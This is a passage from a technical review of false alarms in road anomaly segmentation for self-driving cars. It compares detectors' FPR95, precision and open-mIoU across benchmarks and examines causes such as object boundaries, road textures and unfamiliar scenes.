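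Liu and colleagues tested a simpler method that flags pixels only inside the boxes, using the standard Grounding DINO. FPR95 rose from 7.2% to 21.3% on RoadAnomaly21 and from 0.09% to 15.3% on RoadObstacle21. They attribute the increase to the object detector's errors, which probably matter because a pixel outside every box can never count as anomalous. When they used two thresholds instead, so that a pixel outside the boxes could still be flagged if its score was high enough, the rates fell to 6.5% and 0.08%. The full system, with the uncertainty maps, reached 3.8% and 0.05% in the same experiment.

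A lower FPR95 did not always come with a higher AP. On RoadAnomaly21, adding OoDDINO to RbA cut FPR95 from 11.6% to 7.7% but also lowered AP from 90.9% to 85.6%. On RoadObstacle21, it raised both AP, from 91.8% to 94.5%, and component F1, from 60.9% to 89.9%.

OoDDINO is also slow. With RPL it processes 3.5 images per second, compared with 4.6 for RPL alone. At the slower rate, a car going 100 km/h travels about 8 metres between images. Liu and colleagues say OoDDINO can meet real-time requirements if it processes only selected frames, which would save computation but leave longer gaps between processed images.

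### Larger networks and more data

Part of the fall in FPR95 comes from changes to the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, rather than to the scoring method. Rai and colleagues tried the original Mask2Former with several backbones. With the same scoring method, FPR95 on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images was 89.4% with ResNet-50, the smallest standard backbone, and 36.8% with Swin-S, a larger one of a newer type.

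Hölle and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained a classifier of three small layers on features from DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained on unlabeled images, to separate Cityscapes pixels from pasted COCO objects. A standard version of this classifier had an FPR95 of 7.7% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.53% on RoadObstacle21, better than maximized entropy on both. Their likelihood ratio method, with the same features and training images, lowered the rates to 5.8% and 0.19%. The method helps, but a plain classifier on good features accounts for most of the improvement over the 2021 results.

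The training images also differ. UNO was trained on Mapillary Vistas, a street dataset from around the world, as well as Cityscapes. Hölle and colleagues used only Cityscapes and COCO because training data has a large effect on results. UNO's lead over them on RoadAnomaly21 may therefore come partly from training on a wider variety of ordinary streets. More variety should reduce false alarms because fewer ordinary things would differ from the training images.

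### Conflicting figures

The papers often report different rates for the same older detector. Hölle and colleagues list an FPR95 of 4.6% for RbA on RoadAnomaly21, while Liu and colleagues list 11.6%, as does *LARAD*. The lower figure may come from another version of RbA or from different images.

Some conflicts between papers look like copying errors. Hölle and colleagues give a false positive rate of 50.36% for the detector NFlowJS on RoadObstacle21, where Liu and colleagues give 0.4%. Liu and colleagues also list a component F1 of 50.4% for NFlowJS on that track, so the 50.36% is probably the F1 score entered in the wrong column. Song and Lee list PEBAL, a detector from 2022, at 14.6% on RoadAnomaly21, which is Mask2Anomaly's rate. Other papers agree on 40.8% for PEBAL.

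Hölle and colleagues say their detector has the lowest average FPR95 among leading detectors, at 2.5%, compared with 3.5% for UNO. But the four UNO results in their table average 2.4%, and their own detector averages 2.8% on the same four sets. The table also includes their detector's result on a fifth set, of small obstacles, but has no UNO result for it.

One paper reports two rates for OoDDINO on RoadAnomaly21, 7.8% in the main comparison and 3.8% in the experiments on OoDDINO's components. The corresponding rates for RPL alone are 11.7% and 7.2%. The lower figures probably come from the dataset's ten validation images and the higher ones from its 100 hidden test images. If so, only the higher ones are comparable with other detectors' benchmark results. Song and Lee nevertheless list the 7.2% for RPL next to test results for other detectors.

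LARAD's comparison is the most recent ranking here and uses results on the benchmark's hidden test labels. In it, UNO has the lowest FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21 (1.98%), and OoDDINO has the lowest on RoadObstacle21 (0.05%). The comparison omits the detector of Song and Lee, who report 1.13% on RoadAnomaly21.

### Precision at the new rates

By the precision formula from the 2021 comparison, LARAD's FPR95 of 2.51% on RoadAnomaly21 corresponds to a precision of about 86% at 95% recall, compared with 52% for maximized entropy. On RoadObstacle21, its FPR95 of 0.07% corresponds to about 81%, compared with 27% for maximized entropy. LARAD still wrongly flags around 570 road pixels in an average RoadObstacle21 image, which is about the area of a 24-by-24-pixel patch.

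Fishyscapes Lost & Found is much less flattering. UNO has an AP of 74.8% and an FPR95 of 2.7% on the test images. The share of anomalous pixels there has to be borrowed from the validation set, where 0.23% of pixels are anomalous and 81.13% ordinary. At 95% recall this gives:

- correctly flagged: 0.95 × 0.23% = 0.22% of all pixels
- wrongly flagged: 0.027 × 81.13% = 2.19% of all pixels
- precision: 0.22 / (0.22 + 2.19) = 0.09, or about 9%

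If the test images have the same share of anomalous pixels as the validation images, UNO would wrongly flag ten pixels for each anomalous one it finds. The test images' share could be different, but even if it were twice as high, precision would be only about 17%. On the validation images, where the share is known, UNO has an FPR95 of 1.3%, and its precision is also about 17%.

As with maximized entropy, the low precision at 95% recall is hard to infer from AP. On these images, a detector needs an FPR95 of about 0.27% to reach 50% precision at 95% recall. OoDDINO's FPR95 of 0.06% on the validation images would give 82% precision, but Liu and colleagues report no result on the hidden test images.

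### Higher recall and repeated training

The benchmark tables in these papers give no false positive rates for recall above 95%, although a carmaker might well want to find 98% or 99% of anomalous pixels. Lowering the threshold can never reduce the false positive rate, so the rate at higher recall must be at least FPR95. At 99% recall, UNO's precision on Fishyscapes Lost & Found could be at most about 9.4%, and only if detecting the extra anomalous pixels added no false positives.

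A detector's false positive rate at 99% recall could be far higher than its rate at 95% recall (FPR95). The version of UNO with artificial outliers had an FPR95 of 6.9% on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found and 55.1% on the test images. A likely reason is that slightly more than 5% of the anomalous test pixels scored like ordinary ones. If only 4% had done so, the detector would have had a low FPR95 but a very high false positive rate at 99% recall, and the published figures would not have shown the problem.

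The tables also give one figure per detector, with no range over repeated training runs. That range may be wide. When Rai and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly with six values for the margin between known and foreign pixels, FPR95 on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found varied from 9.5% to 14.9%. The best and worst results came from neighbouring values, and there was no steady trend across the six, so the variation looks more like chance than an effect of the margin. If chance can move the rate by several percentage points on that set, a lead of one or two points there is weak evidence that a detector is better.

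## False alarms at the boundaries between objects

With a threshold low enough for 95% recall, many detectors flag the outlines of cars, kerbs and poles as well as the obstacles. Researchers often describe these boundaries as the main source of false positives. Jung and colleagues' standardized max logits method, published in 2021, includes a step designed specifically for boundaries. On their test images, that step removed only a small share of the false positives, far less than the step that corrects for differences between classes.

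### Why edges get high scores

A typical segmentation network computes its logits on a grid coarser than the image and interpolates between grid points to get values for every pixel. Suppose one grid point lies on a car, with logits of 12 for car and 4 for road, and the next lies on asphalt, with 4 for car and 12 for road. Halfway between them, both logits are 8. The largest logit drops from 12 to 8, and if the logits for all other classes are much lower, the largest softmax probability drops from over 0.999 to 0.5. Either score makes the edge look anomalous, even though it contains only car and road.

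Thin objects can have this problem across their whole width. A distant pole may be narrower than the grid spacing, so it has no interior where the network could be confident.

### Standardizing, suppressing and smoothing

The method works on the output of an existing network and needs no pictures of foreign objects. Its first step deals with the classes. For a pixel x that the network labels as class k, the standardized score is

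S(x) = (L(x) − μₖ) / σₖ

where L(x) is the pixel's largest logit, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the largest logit over all training pixels that the network labels as k. The anomaly score is −S(x).

Suppose the largest logit averages 14 on road and 8 on trains, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. A dog that the network labels as road has a largest logit of 9, and a real train has 7. The train looks more anomalous by raw logit because its value is lower. After standardizing, the dog gets (9 − 14) / 2 = −2.5 and the train gets (7 − 8) / 2 = −0.5, so the dog looks more anomalous.

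The second step, boundary suppression, runs in four rounds. The first round treats every pixel within 8 steps of a different predicted class as boundary, counting steps horizontally and vertically. It replaces a boundary pixel's score with the average score of the non-boundary pixels in the 3-by-3 window around it. The later rounds do the same with widths of 6, 4 and 2, working from the outside of the boundary zone inwards. With these settings, the average includes only pixels of the same predicted class as the boundary pixel, because a non-boundary pixel has no other class within two steps. Scores at the edge of a car are therefore replaced using scores from the car's interior, and scores on the road beside it using scores from the road.

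Suppression doesn't change scores inside objects, where some pixels also score very differently from their surroundings. The third step smooths these out by replacing each score with a weighted average over a 7-by-7 grid of points spaced 6 pixels apart. The weights fall off from the centre in a bell curve.

Jung and colleagues tested the steps on the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, with these results in percent:

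| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 18.77 | 38.13 |
| Standardized | 27.61 | 15.46 |
| Standardized, with suppression | 31.63 | 14.58 |
| Standardized, with smoothing | 36.00 | 15.65 |
| Standardized, with both | 36.55 | 14.53 |

Standardizing produced 22.7 points of the 23.6-point drop in FPR95. Suppression lowered it by another 0.9 points and smoothing by almost nothing, although the two together raised AP by nearly 9 points. Smoothing without suppression raised FPR95 slightly. Jung and colleagues suggest this may be because smoothing spreads the high scores of edges into the interiors beside them. Suppression also takes most of the extra computing time, adding about 13 milliseconds to the 61 that the network needs for each image, while standardizing adds less than one.

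The full method also worked with three smaller networks, where it cut the FPR95 of the largest logit by about half or more. It did much worse on bare road. Rai and colleagues list its FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 as 36.8%, compared with 16.6% for plain maximum softmax. The two results may come from different networks, but the method helps less there anyway, because most of the evaluated pixels presumably get the label road, and standardizing doesn't change the order of pixels within one class.

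Jung and colleagues also applied suppression and smoothing to scores they had not standardized. FPR95 rose by 3.2 points for maximum softmax and by 2.6 for the largest logit. They explain that the same logit means different things in different classes, so calculations that combine neighbouring logits give wrong results. This explanation fits smoothing better than suppression, because only smoothing averages across class borders. They tested the two steps only together, so the increase is not evidence that suppression by itself raises FPR95.

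They warn that smoothing might remove obstacles as small as noise. This could happen because the centre of the pattern carries about 16% of the total weight, and its nearest neighbours are 6 pixels away. If an obstacle is at most 6 pixels across, about 84% of its smoothed score comes from whatever surrounds it, usually road. At the centre of an obstacle 22 pixels across, about 78% of the smoothed score comes from the obstacle itself. Losing a few tiny obstacles would hardly change FPR95.

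### Whether boundaries are the main source

Rai and colleagues name false positives as one of the main problems in anomaly segmentation, "particularly around object boundaries", and attribute them to scoring each pixel independently. Their example images show DenseHybrid and maximized entropy flagging the edges of objects and stretches of background. They also criticize boundary suppression because it needs tuning for each dataset. Their refinement mask worked well on the same validation images, but it removes whole background regions along with their edges, so its success doesn't show how many of the false positives were at boundaries.

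A rough count suggests that edges can't account for most of the 38.13% false positive rate. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) reports that Lost and Found images have 2048×1024 pixels. With 81% of them ordinary, scoring pixels by the largest logit wrongly flags about 650,000 per image. The boundary zone in the first round of suppression is 16 pixels wide, 8 on each side of a class change. To hold 650,000 pixels, the zone would have to follow about 40,000 pixels of boundary, or twenty lines across the full width of the image. That seems like too much boundary for these fairly empty streets, so a large part of the false positives must lie inside objects and surfaces.

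After standardizing, the count drops to about 260,000, or eight such lines, and many of these pixels could plausibly lie at edges. Yet suppression lowered FPR95 by only 6% of its value, from 15.46% to 14.58%. Boundary pixels may well make up more than 6% of the false positives, because, as Jung and colleagues note, a boundary pixel can remain a false positive if the neighbours used to correct its score also have high anomaly scores.

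A newer experiment also suggests that false positives can cover whole surfaces. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) divide the image into segments with SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model, and average the anomaly scores within each segment. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, this raised FPR95 for all three detectors they tried, even though averaging should dilute a thin line of high scores along an edge. FPR95 rose from 1.3% to 2.7% for UNO, from 8.9% to 13.0% for PixOOD and from 2.5% to 6.7% for their own detector, SAFe, although AP also went up in all three cases. Delić and colleagues explain that averaging can raise the scores of entire segments that contain nothing anomalous. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) similarly describes Mask2Anomaly as prone to false positives in normal regions such as trees or sky.

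The claim that false alarms concentrate at boundaries is probably more accurate at stricter thresholds. Boundary suppression raised AP by 4 points, and AP depends mostly on precision at lower recall. As the threshold drops, edge pixels may be among the first ordinary pixels flagged. At 95% recall, the detector also flags large areas of wall, vegetation or flat road, so edges make up a smaller share of the false alarms.

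### What the 95% threshold does to ordinary images

When a detector wrongly flags a pixel, the car also loses a label that may have been correct, so part of a pedestrian or the road is treated as an unknown object. *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) stresses that this matters for safety because a network that fails to identify a person crossing the road can cause a fatal accident.

Jung and colleagues measured the loss of segmentation accuracy on the Cityscapes validation images, ordinary street scenes much like the training images. They set each detector's threshold to give 95% recall on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, then relabelled every Cityscapes pixel past that threshold as an unexpected object. The network's mIoU was 80.33% without a detector. It fell to 19.22% with maximum softmax, 26.19% with the largest logit and 68.65% with the full standardized method.

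If a detector flagged the same share of every class, mIoU would fall by roughly that share. The three scores had FPR95 values of 45.6%, 38.1% and 14.5% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, so one would expect an mIoU of about 44%, 50% and 69%. The standardized method comes out almost exactly as expected, while the other two do far worse. Their false alarms probably fall mostly on classes with few pixels, such as poles, riders and trains, which count as much as road in the average. Standardizing should spread the false alarms more evenly, and it apparently did. (The expected values assume that the detectors flag as much of a Cityscapes image as of a Lost and Found image, which may not be true.)

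### Open-mIoU

Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, turned this kind of test into a standard measure, open-mIoU. They set the threshold at 95% recall, let the detector overrule the network's label wherever it flags a pixel, and compute for each known class k:

open-IoUₖ = TPₖ / (TPₖ + FPₖ + FNₖ)

The formula is the usual one for intersection over union, but it also counts the detector's errors. FPₖ also includes anomalous pixels that the system labels as k, and FNₖ also includes pixels of class k that the detector flags. Open-mIoU is the average over the known classes only. With a perfect detector it would equal the ordinary mIoU, so the gap between the two measures how much the detector's errors lower the score.

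Grcić and colleagues used StreetHazards, a set of computer-generated street scenes, because at the time no other dataset had suitable labels for both known classes and anomalies. They chose the threshold in one virtual town and measured the result in another, then swapped the towns. mIoU fell from 65.0% to 35.1% with maximum softmax and to 41.2% with the largest logit. DenseHybrid did best, but its mIoU fell from 63.0% to 45.8%.

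Laskar and colleagues later labelled both known classes and anomalies in real photographs from Indian roads. The following results, in percent, are for their still images. Laskar and colleagues reported the UNO and PixOOD results in 2025, and Delić and colleagues added those for SAFe in 2026.

| Detector | Street images used for training | FPR95 | mIoU | Open-mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | Indian roads | 3.0 | 73.7 | 68.4 |
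| UNO | Cityscapes | 92.9 | 68.1 | 12.0 |
| PixOOD | Indian roads | 39.4 | 65.8 | 47.8 |
| PixOOD | Cityscapes | 73.7 | 56.3 | 20.4 |
| SAFe | Indian roads | 17.7 | 64.5 | 23.7 |
| SAFe | Cityscapes | 16.9 | 52.7 | 24.5 |

With training images from the same roads, UNO loses only about 5 points of mIoU at 95% recall. After training on Cityscapes, it still recognises the known classes nearly as well, but applying the 95% recall threshold removes most of that accuracy. At a false positive rate of 5%, the Cityscapes version detects 79.1% of the anomalous pixels and keeps an mIoU of 65.6%. Raising recall from 79% to 95% lowers its mIoU by another 54 points.

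SAFe has a much lower FPR95 than PixOOD on these images but a lower open-mIoU when both train on Indian roads. If SAFe's false alarms were spread evenly, its open-mIoU would be about 53% instead of 23.7%. The likely cause is a filter that sets the anomaly score to the image's minimum wherever SAM3 finds road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. These classes cover much of a street scene, so the filter keeps FPR95 low. The remaining false alarms fall on everything else, including cars, people, poles and signs. For a self-driving car, a false alarm on a parked van may be less harmful than one on empty road, since the car should not drive into the van's space under either label. Open-mIoU counts only the lost label, so it does not reflect this difference in harm.

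The same loss shows up with lidar, a laser scanner that measures the surroundings as a cloud of points. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) placed objects such as ladders and office chairs on or beside the road and recorded real driving scenes in places such as city centres, rural roads and industrial areas, in clear weather, rain, snow and darkness. They set each detector's threshold at 95% recall on validation scenes and kept it fixed for the test scenes, as a carmaker would have to. Thresholding reduced the best detector, LIDO, from an mIoU of 41.0% on the known classes to 23.0%. Its intersection over union for the unknown objects was 1.07%, so only about one in 93 points it flagged belonged to an unknown object.

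## False alarms on the road surface

A car can usually ignore a false alarm on a wall or a treetop because it won't drive there. An alarm in its own lane is harder to dismiss, since the car may hit a real obstacle if it ignores the alarm and may brake for a shadow if it responds. The road surface also has many things that can trigger false alarms, such as shadows, painted markings, manhole covers, wet or repaired patches and leaves.

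### Why flat patches get high scores

A detector can give a high anomaly score to a stretch of road with no obstacle on it. *LARAD* describes a texture bias in which detectors react to unfamiliar texture and ignore whether an object belongs where it is. The paper focuses on missed obstacles, such as a traffic cone in the lane, which looks familiar because cones often stand at the roadside. But a detector that relies on texture should also raise false alarms on asphalt with an unusual texture.

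Networks built for related tasks make similar mistakes. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes road repairs and guardrail shadows that lane detectors can mistake for lane markings. A crack detector in *Pixel-Level Pavement Distress Assessment Using Instance Segmentation* (2026) flagged painted markings and oil stains. In *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024), several networks flagged reflections on the floor as obstacles. Wet asphalt could plausibly cause the same error.

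Harmless and dangerous objects can be the same size in an image. At the Cityscapes camera's focal length of 2,265 pixels, a 10 cm leaf 5 metres away and an 80 cm box 40 metres away are both about 45 pixels wide. In their 2022 paper, Lis and colleagues therefore gave their network a perspective map, which contains the pixel width of a one-metre object at each point on the road. They also scaled the obstacles they pasted into training images to fit their distance. Together the two changes raised component F1 on RoadObstacle21 from 43.7% to 67.1%, while AP rose only from 73.3% to 75.2%. Much of the gain came from removing small false alarms near the car, which cover too few pixels to affect AP much. These false alarms matter for braking because there is little time to check a nearby detection again.

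Whether an alarm on a surface patch counts as false depends on the labels. On RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues label all drivable road as "not obstacle", including parts that look different from the rest. In RoadAnomaly, at least one manhole is labeled "anomaly", so ignoring it counts as an error.

### Checking whether a segment is flat

A shadow lies flat on the road and a crate doesn't. A method from September 2026 uses this difference to filter out false alarms. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, combine two large pretrained models without training either of them further. SAM 2 outlines whatever region a user points to, and Depth Anything V2 estimates depth from a single image. The system works as follows:

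1. **Road mask.** The system gives SAM 2 three points low in the image as examples of road, two points higher up as examples of other things, and a box around the lowest 70% of the image. Of the masks that SAM 2 proposes, it takes the one with the highest predicted quality that covers more than 10% of the image and touches the bottom edge.
2. **Scores.** SAM 2 also gives each pixel a logit for belonging to the road. The anomaly score is 1 − σ(logit), where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Clear road scores close to 0, and an obstacle appears as a high-scoring hole in the road. The system groups pixels above 0.5 into segments.
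3. **Wider mask.** SAM 2 tends to stop a few pixels short of kerbs and guardrails, which leaves thin false segments along the edge. The system fills the holes in the mask and widens it by 10 pixels to absorb them.
4. **Implausible segments.** The system removes segments smaller than 200 pixels, which are mostly noise. It also removes segments of 500 pixels or more that touch the bottom of the image, because these are usually the car's own bonnet.
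5. **Flatness.** The system rescales the depth values in each image to run from 0 to 1, with higher values for nearer things. It compares the median inside each segment with the median in a ring of road around it, and discards the segment if the two differ by less than 0.001.

The ring is necessary because the road gets farther away towards the horizon. Suppose the road fills the lowest 500 rows of the image and the depth value rises evenly from 0 at the horizon to 1 at the bottom, or 0.002 per row. A manhole cover 40 rows high has the same median as an even ring around it, so the system discards it. A box 40 rows high stands upright, so its whole face is about as near as its base, 20 rows below its centre. Its median therefore differs from the ring's by 20 × 0.002 = 0.04, forty times the threshold. The check ignores the sign of the difference, so an open hole would also count as an obstacle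 if the depth model detected it.

Varghese and colleagues chose a very low threshold so that the check removes only segments with virtually no measurable difference in depth. If a shadow runs along the kerb, the ring has road on only one side, so its median can easily be a row or more away from the shadow's. One row makes a difference of 0.002, which is enough to keep the shadow as an obstacle. A threshold of 0.01 would remove more shadows, but it would also remove any upright obstacle less than 10 rows high, such as a plank across the lane some distance ahead.

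### Results and ablations

The method's FPR95 is 3.2% on Lost and Found, 3.8% on RoadObstacle21 and 69.7% on RoadAnomaly21. Varghese and colleagues attribute the RoadAnomaly21 figure to anomalies outside the road, which the method isn't meant to find. The scoring formula probably contributes too. SAM 2's confidence that something isn't road is as high for a building as for an obstacle, so ordinary buildings and trees also get high scores.

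Even on the road surface, a false positive rate of 3.8% is high by 2026 standards. By the precision formula used for the 2021 detectors, it corresponds to about 7% precision at 95% recall on RoadObstacle21, compared with about 81% for LARAD. Unlike this method, however, LARAD needed training on anomalies.

These rates don't measure the flatness check at all. Neither the size filters nor the check changes the pixel scores, so FPR95 is the same with and without them. It depends on how the system prompts SAM 2, as an ablation shows (an ablation tests a method with parts of it missing). Varghese and colleagues ran it on Lost and Found and on Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS), a set of 20 videos with 1,129 labelled images. All figures are in percent:

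| Prompt | SOS AP | SOS FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One road point | 7.1 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| Three road points, two others | 18.9 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| The same points and the box | 93.3 | 0.2 | 71.1 | 3.2 |

The box made a large difference because without it SAM 2 sometimes took other regions with a similar texture for road. The effect of the filters appears only in component F1, also in percent:

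| Filters applied so far | SOS | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| Wider road mask | 2.93 | 48.87 |
| Bonnet removed | 2.91 | 49.14 |
| Small segments removed | 23.02 | 48.89 |
| Flat segments removed | 33.65 | 49.58 |

The flatness check added more than 10 points on SOS but only 0.7 on Lost and Found. Varghese and colleagues take the smaller gain as a sign that depth helps even where the simpler filters already work well, but it is weak evidence for that. False alarms remain after all the filters. In RoadObstacle21, an average of only 46% of each remaining segment's area lies on an obstacle.

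### Obstacles that the filters can remove

Varghese and colleagues acknowledge that their depth criterion suits three-dimensional obstacles and not flat ones, such as spills and some debris. They argue that flat objects are usually less dangerous, and that the earlier scores already capture them in part. The argument about danger is fair for a leaf or a sheet of paper, but less so for spilled oil. The earlier scores don't help a car that acts on the final segments, because the depth check discards a flat segment however high its score.

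They also describe the check as preserving recall by construction. This is true of recall computed from the pixel scores, which the check doesn't change. But the recall of whole obstacles can only stay the same or fall, because the check only removes segments and may remove a real obstacle.

An upright obstacle can fail the check too, if the depth model doesn't recognise it. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) pasted objects into road images and ran MonoDepth, an earlier depth network, on them. MonoDepth recognised a car as an obstacle but treated a fridge and a dog as flat road. A flatness check based on that depth map would have discarded both, although anomaly detectors are meant to find such objects. Depth Anything V2 is much newer and may well do better, but Varghese and colleagues report no separate test of its depth estimates on unusual objects.

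Measuring depth instead of estimating it from one image avoids this weakness. *UNCOVER* (2024), which presents a real-time detector for unknown objects, used depth from stereo cameras to filter detections and got fewer false positives with every detector it tried. Recall also rose, because the evaluation counted only the top 100 detections and removing false ones made room for correct ones. But in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a standard program for removing the ground from lidar data worked well only at short range. Farther away, it often left pieces of road behind or removed objects along with the ground.

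The simpler filters can also remove real obstacles:

- With the Cityscapes focal length, a 30 cm box covers fewer than 200 pixels from about 48 metres away, which a car at 100 km/h covers in 1.7 seconds. The system can't report the box until the car is closer than that.
- The bonnet filter relies on the fact that obstacles rarely span the whole image while touching its lower edge. But the rule tests only area and contact with the edge, so it would also remove a narrow object directly in front of the car.
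- A nearby obstacle may lie on one of the three points that the system gives SAM 2 as examples of road. SAM 2 could then treat the obstacle as road, and its score would be low from the start.

### Comparing the road with a repainted version

Road inpainting, the detector with an FPR95 of 47.1% on RoadObstacle21 in 2021, doesn't use depth. It erases a square of road 200 pixels wide, and a general-purpose network repaints it from the surrounding 400-by-400 region. If a square covers only part of an obstacle, the network may paint the missing part back in, so the squares overlap heavily to make it likely that at least one contains the whole obstacle. The method averages the overlapping results, and a second network, called the discrepancy network, compares the repainted road with the original.

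In one example, the repainted road keeps the shadows of trees, probably because they extend beyond each square and the network can reconstruct them from the surroundings. A manhole cover in plain asphalt has no such continuation, so the network should erase it as it does an obstacle. The discrepancy network then has to classify the difference as harmless.

In their 2020 paper, Lis and colleagues tested the effect of this second network on 105 daylight images that later became part of RoadObstacle21. When they replaced the discrepancy network with a plain comparison of pixel colours, FPR95 rose from 2.3% to 40.2%. Markings, fine texture and imperfect repainting all cause colour differences, which a plain comparison can't separate from those caused by obstacles.

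Repainting mattered much less. With two copies of the original image as input and nothing erased, the discrepancy network had an FPR95 of 2.8%. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, FPR95 was 2.9% without repainting and 3.1% with it. The method therefore seems to ignore harmless patches mostly because its network is trained to tell obstacles from road. Comparing the image with a clean road adds only a little in daylight.

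Training images can cause false alarms on rough asphalt. Lis and colleagues made theirs by pasting people, vehicles and signs from Cityscapes onto the road. Pasted objects have sharp edges, so the network became too sensitive to fine detail and flagged roads rougher than those in Cityscapes. Adding random noise to the training images exposed the network to rough textures. The noise lowered FPR95 from 14.8% to 2.3% on the daylight images, but left it at 3.1% on the Fishyscapes validation images, which have smoother roads. This is some of the best evidence that road texture causes false alarms, because the two versions differed only in the noise.

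### Letting similar pixels influence each other

On an unusual surface, some pixels may still look like road to the network while others don't. Zeng and Tomite (2024), in *Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes*, use the pixels of each kind to correct one another before an existing detector computes its scores. The network describes each pixel by a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their method mixes the embeddings over several steps:

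mₜ₊₁ = α S mₜ + (1 − α) m₀

Here m₀ holds the original embeddings and mₜ those after t steps. S contains the weight that each pixel gives to every other pixel. The weights rise steeply with similarity, so a pixel with a similarity of 0.95 gets about 150 times the weight of one with 0.90. With α at 0.99, 99% of each new embedding comes from similar pixels and 1% from the original. Pixels of the same surface therefore end up with similar embeddings, and the detector tends to give them similar scores.

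The method needs no training, and Zeng and Tomite added it to four existing detectors. FPR95 before and after, in percent:

| Detector | RoadAnomaly before | RoadAnomaly after | FS Lost & Found (validation) before | FS Lost & Found (validation) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 44.6 | 36.8 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Balanced Energy | 41.5 | 32.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 14.0 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| RbA | 6.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

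The gains are larger on RoadAnomaly, whose roads differ more from those in Cityscapes. In one image of a boar on a gravel road, PEBAL flags much of the gravel. After the random walk, the embeddings of gravel and boar separate clearly, except for some road pixels at the animal's outline. In another example, RbA flags parts of the road but misses the manhole that is labelled as an anomaly. The random walk corrects both errors.

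RoadObstacle21 is a better test of false alarms on the road surface because it evaluates only that area. With RbA, the random walk lowered FPR95 on this dataset from 0.46% to 0.28%. The average share of a flagged segment that lies on an obstacle rose from 58.8% to 72.5%, while the average overlap with the labelled obstacles hardly changed (58.4% to 58.9%). So the improvement came mostly from removing false alarms rather than covering more of the obstacles.

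The method is slow because it compares every pixel with every other. With the image split into four parts, it cut RbA's speed from 11.1 images per second to 2.0. With 64 parts, the speed was 6.3 images per second and the FPR95 on RoadAnomaly was 5.4% instead of 5.3%. Zeng and Tomite add that the method is limited when the underlying network is badly wrong. If the network recognises none of a gravel road as road, averaging its pixels presumably won't help.

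### Road polygons and CLIP

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, July 2026) adds a road check to Maskomaly, a detector that derives anomaly scores from an ordinary Mask2Former network. Yan and Elger found that the 20th of the network's 100 masks consistently covers the road. Their method traces the outline of that mask, fills it in to make a polygon, and treats any gap in the mask as a possible obstacle. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a written description, compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes. If one fits with a confidence above 0.8, the gap counts as a known object. Otherwise, its pixels get an anomaly score of 0.99.

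FPR95 fell from 35.7% to 11.2% on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, and from 2.8% to 0.4% on the 30 validation images of RoadObstacle21. On RoadAnomaly it stayed at 28.9%. Yan and Elger didn't test the polygon and CLIP separately, so it isn't clear which produced the gains. FPR95 falls when real obstacles score higher as well as when false alarms are removed, and a filled polygon could raise those scores without CLIP.

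Yan and Elger introduced CLIP to remove cars, pedestrians and other known objects inside the polygon, not shadows. A shadow might still pass as harmless if CLIP matches it to the description of a road. But if CLIP is unsure, the shadow gets a score of 0.99, probably higher than it had before. They report no results for shadows or markings.

### How often each cause occurs

Nobody seems to have published a count of false alarms by cause, such as shadows, markings, manhole covers or reflections. The evidence is mostly example images that researchers chose to illustrate a problem or to show their method solving it. These images are good evidence that a detector can flag leaves or gravel and that a method can sometimes prevent this, but they can't show how common each kind of false alarm is or whether the method fails on similar patches elsewhere.

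The available counts sort false alarms by detector, as in Chan and colleagues, or by distance, as in Lis and colleagues' 2022 paper. The perspective method in the 2022 paper produced far fewer false alarms near the car, where leaves and tile edges look largest, but Lis and colleagues did not record what each alarm was.

The component F1 scores of Varghese and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many false segments are small specks and how many are flat patches. If their system finds half of the obstacles on SOS both before and after filtering, there would be about 33 false segments per obstacle before the size filter, 2.8 after it and 1.5 after the flatness check. Small specks would make up over 90% of the false segments, and the flatness check would remove about half of the rest. On Lost and Found, under the same assumption, the flatness check would reduce false segments per obstacle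 from 0.55 to 0.52. Flat patches may therefore be a common cause of larger false alarms on SOS and a minor one on Lost and Found, though the lenient threshold probably leaves many flat patches uncounted in both datasets.

Maximized entropy produced only 151 false components on RoadObstacle21 in 2021, few enough for one person to sort and count by hand.

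## False alarms on unusual known objects and in unfamiliar places

Detectors also raise false alarms on odd-looking objects from known classes, such as a truck with a strange body or a pedestrian in a carnival costume. When fog, a gravel road or a foreign city makes the whole scene look odd, false alarms may cover most of the image. In both cases, the anomaly score measures how strange a pixel looks, but the label depends only on whether the pixel's class is on the list of known classes. Unfamiliar scenes seem to cause far more false alarms than odd objects do. In one experiment, adding fog, colour changes and blur to the test images raised a detector's FPR95 from 1.5% to 97.2%.

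### Odd objects and odd scenes

A semantic shift is the appearance of a new class, and a covariate shift, or domain shift, is a change in how known classes look. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ from what its designers expected.

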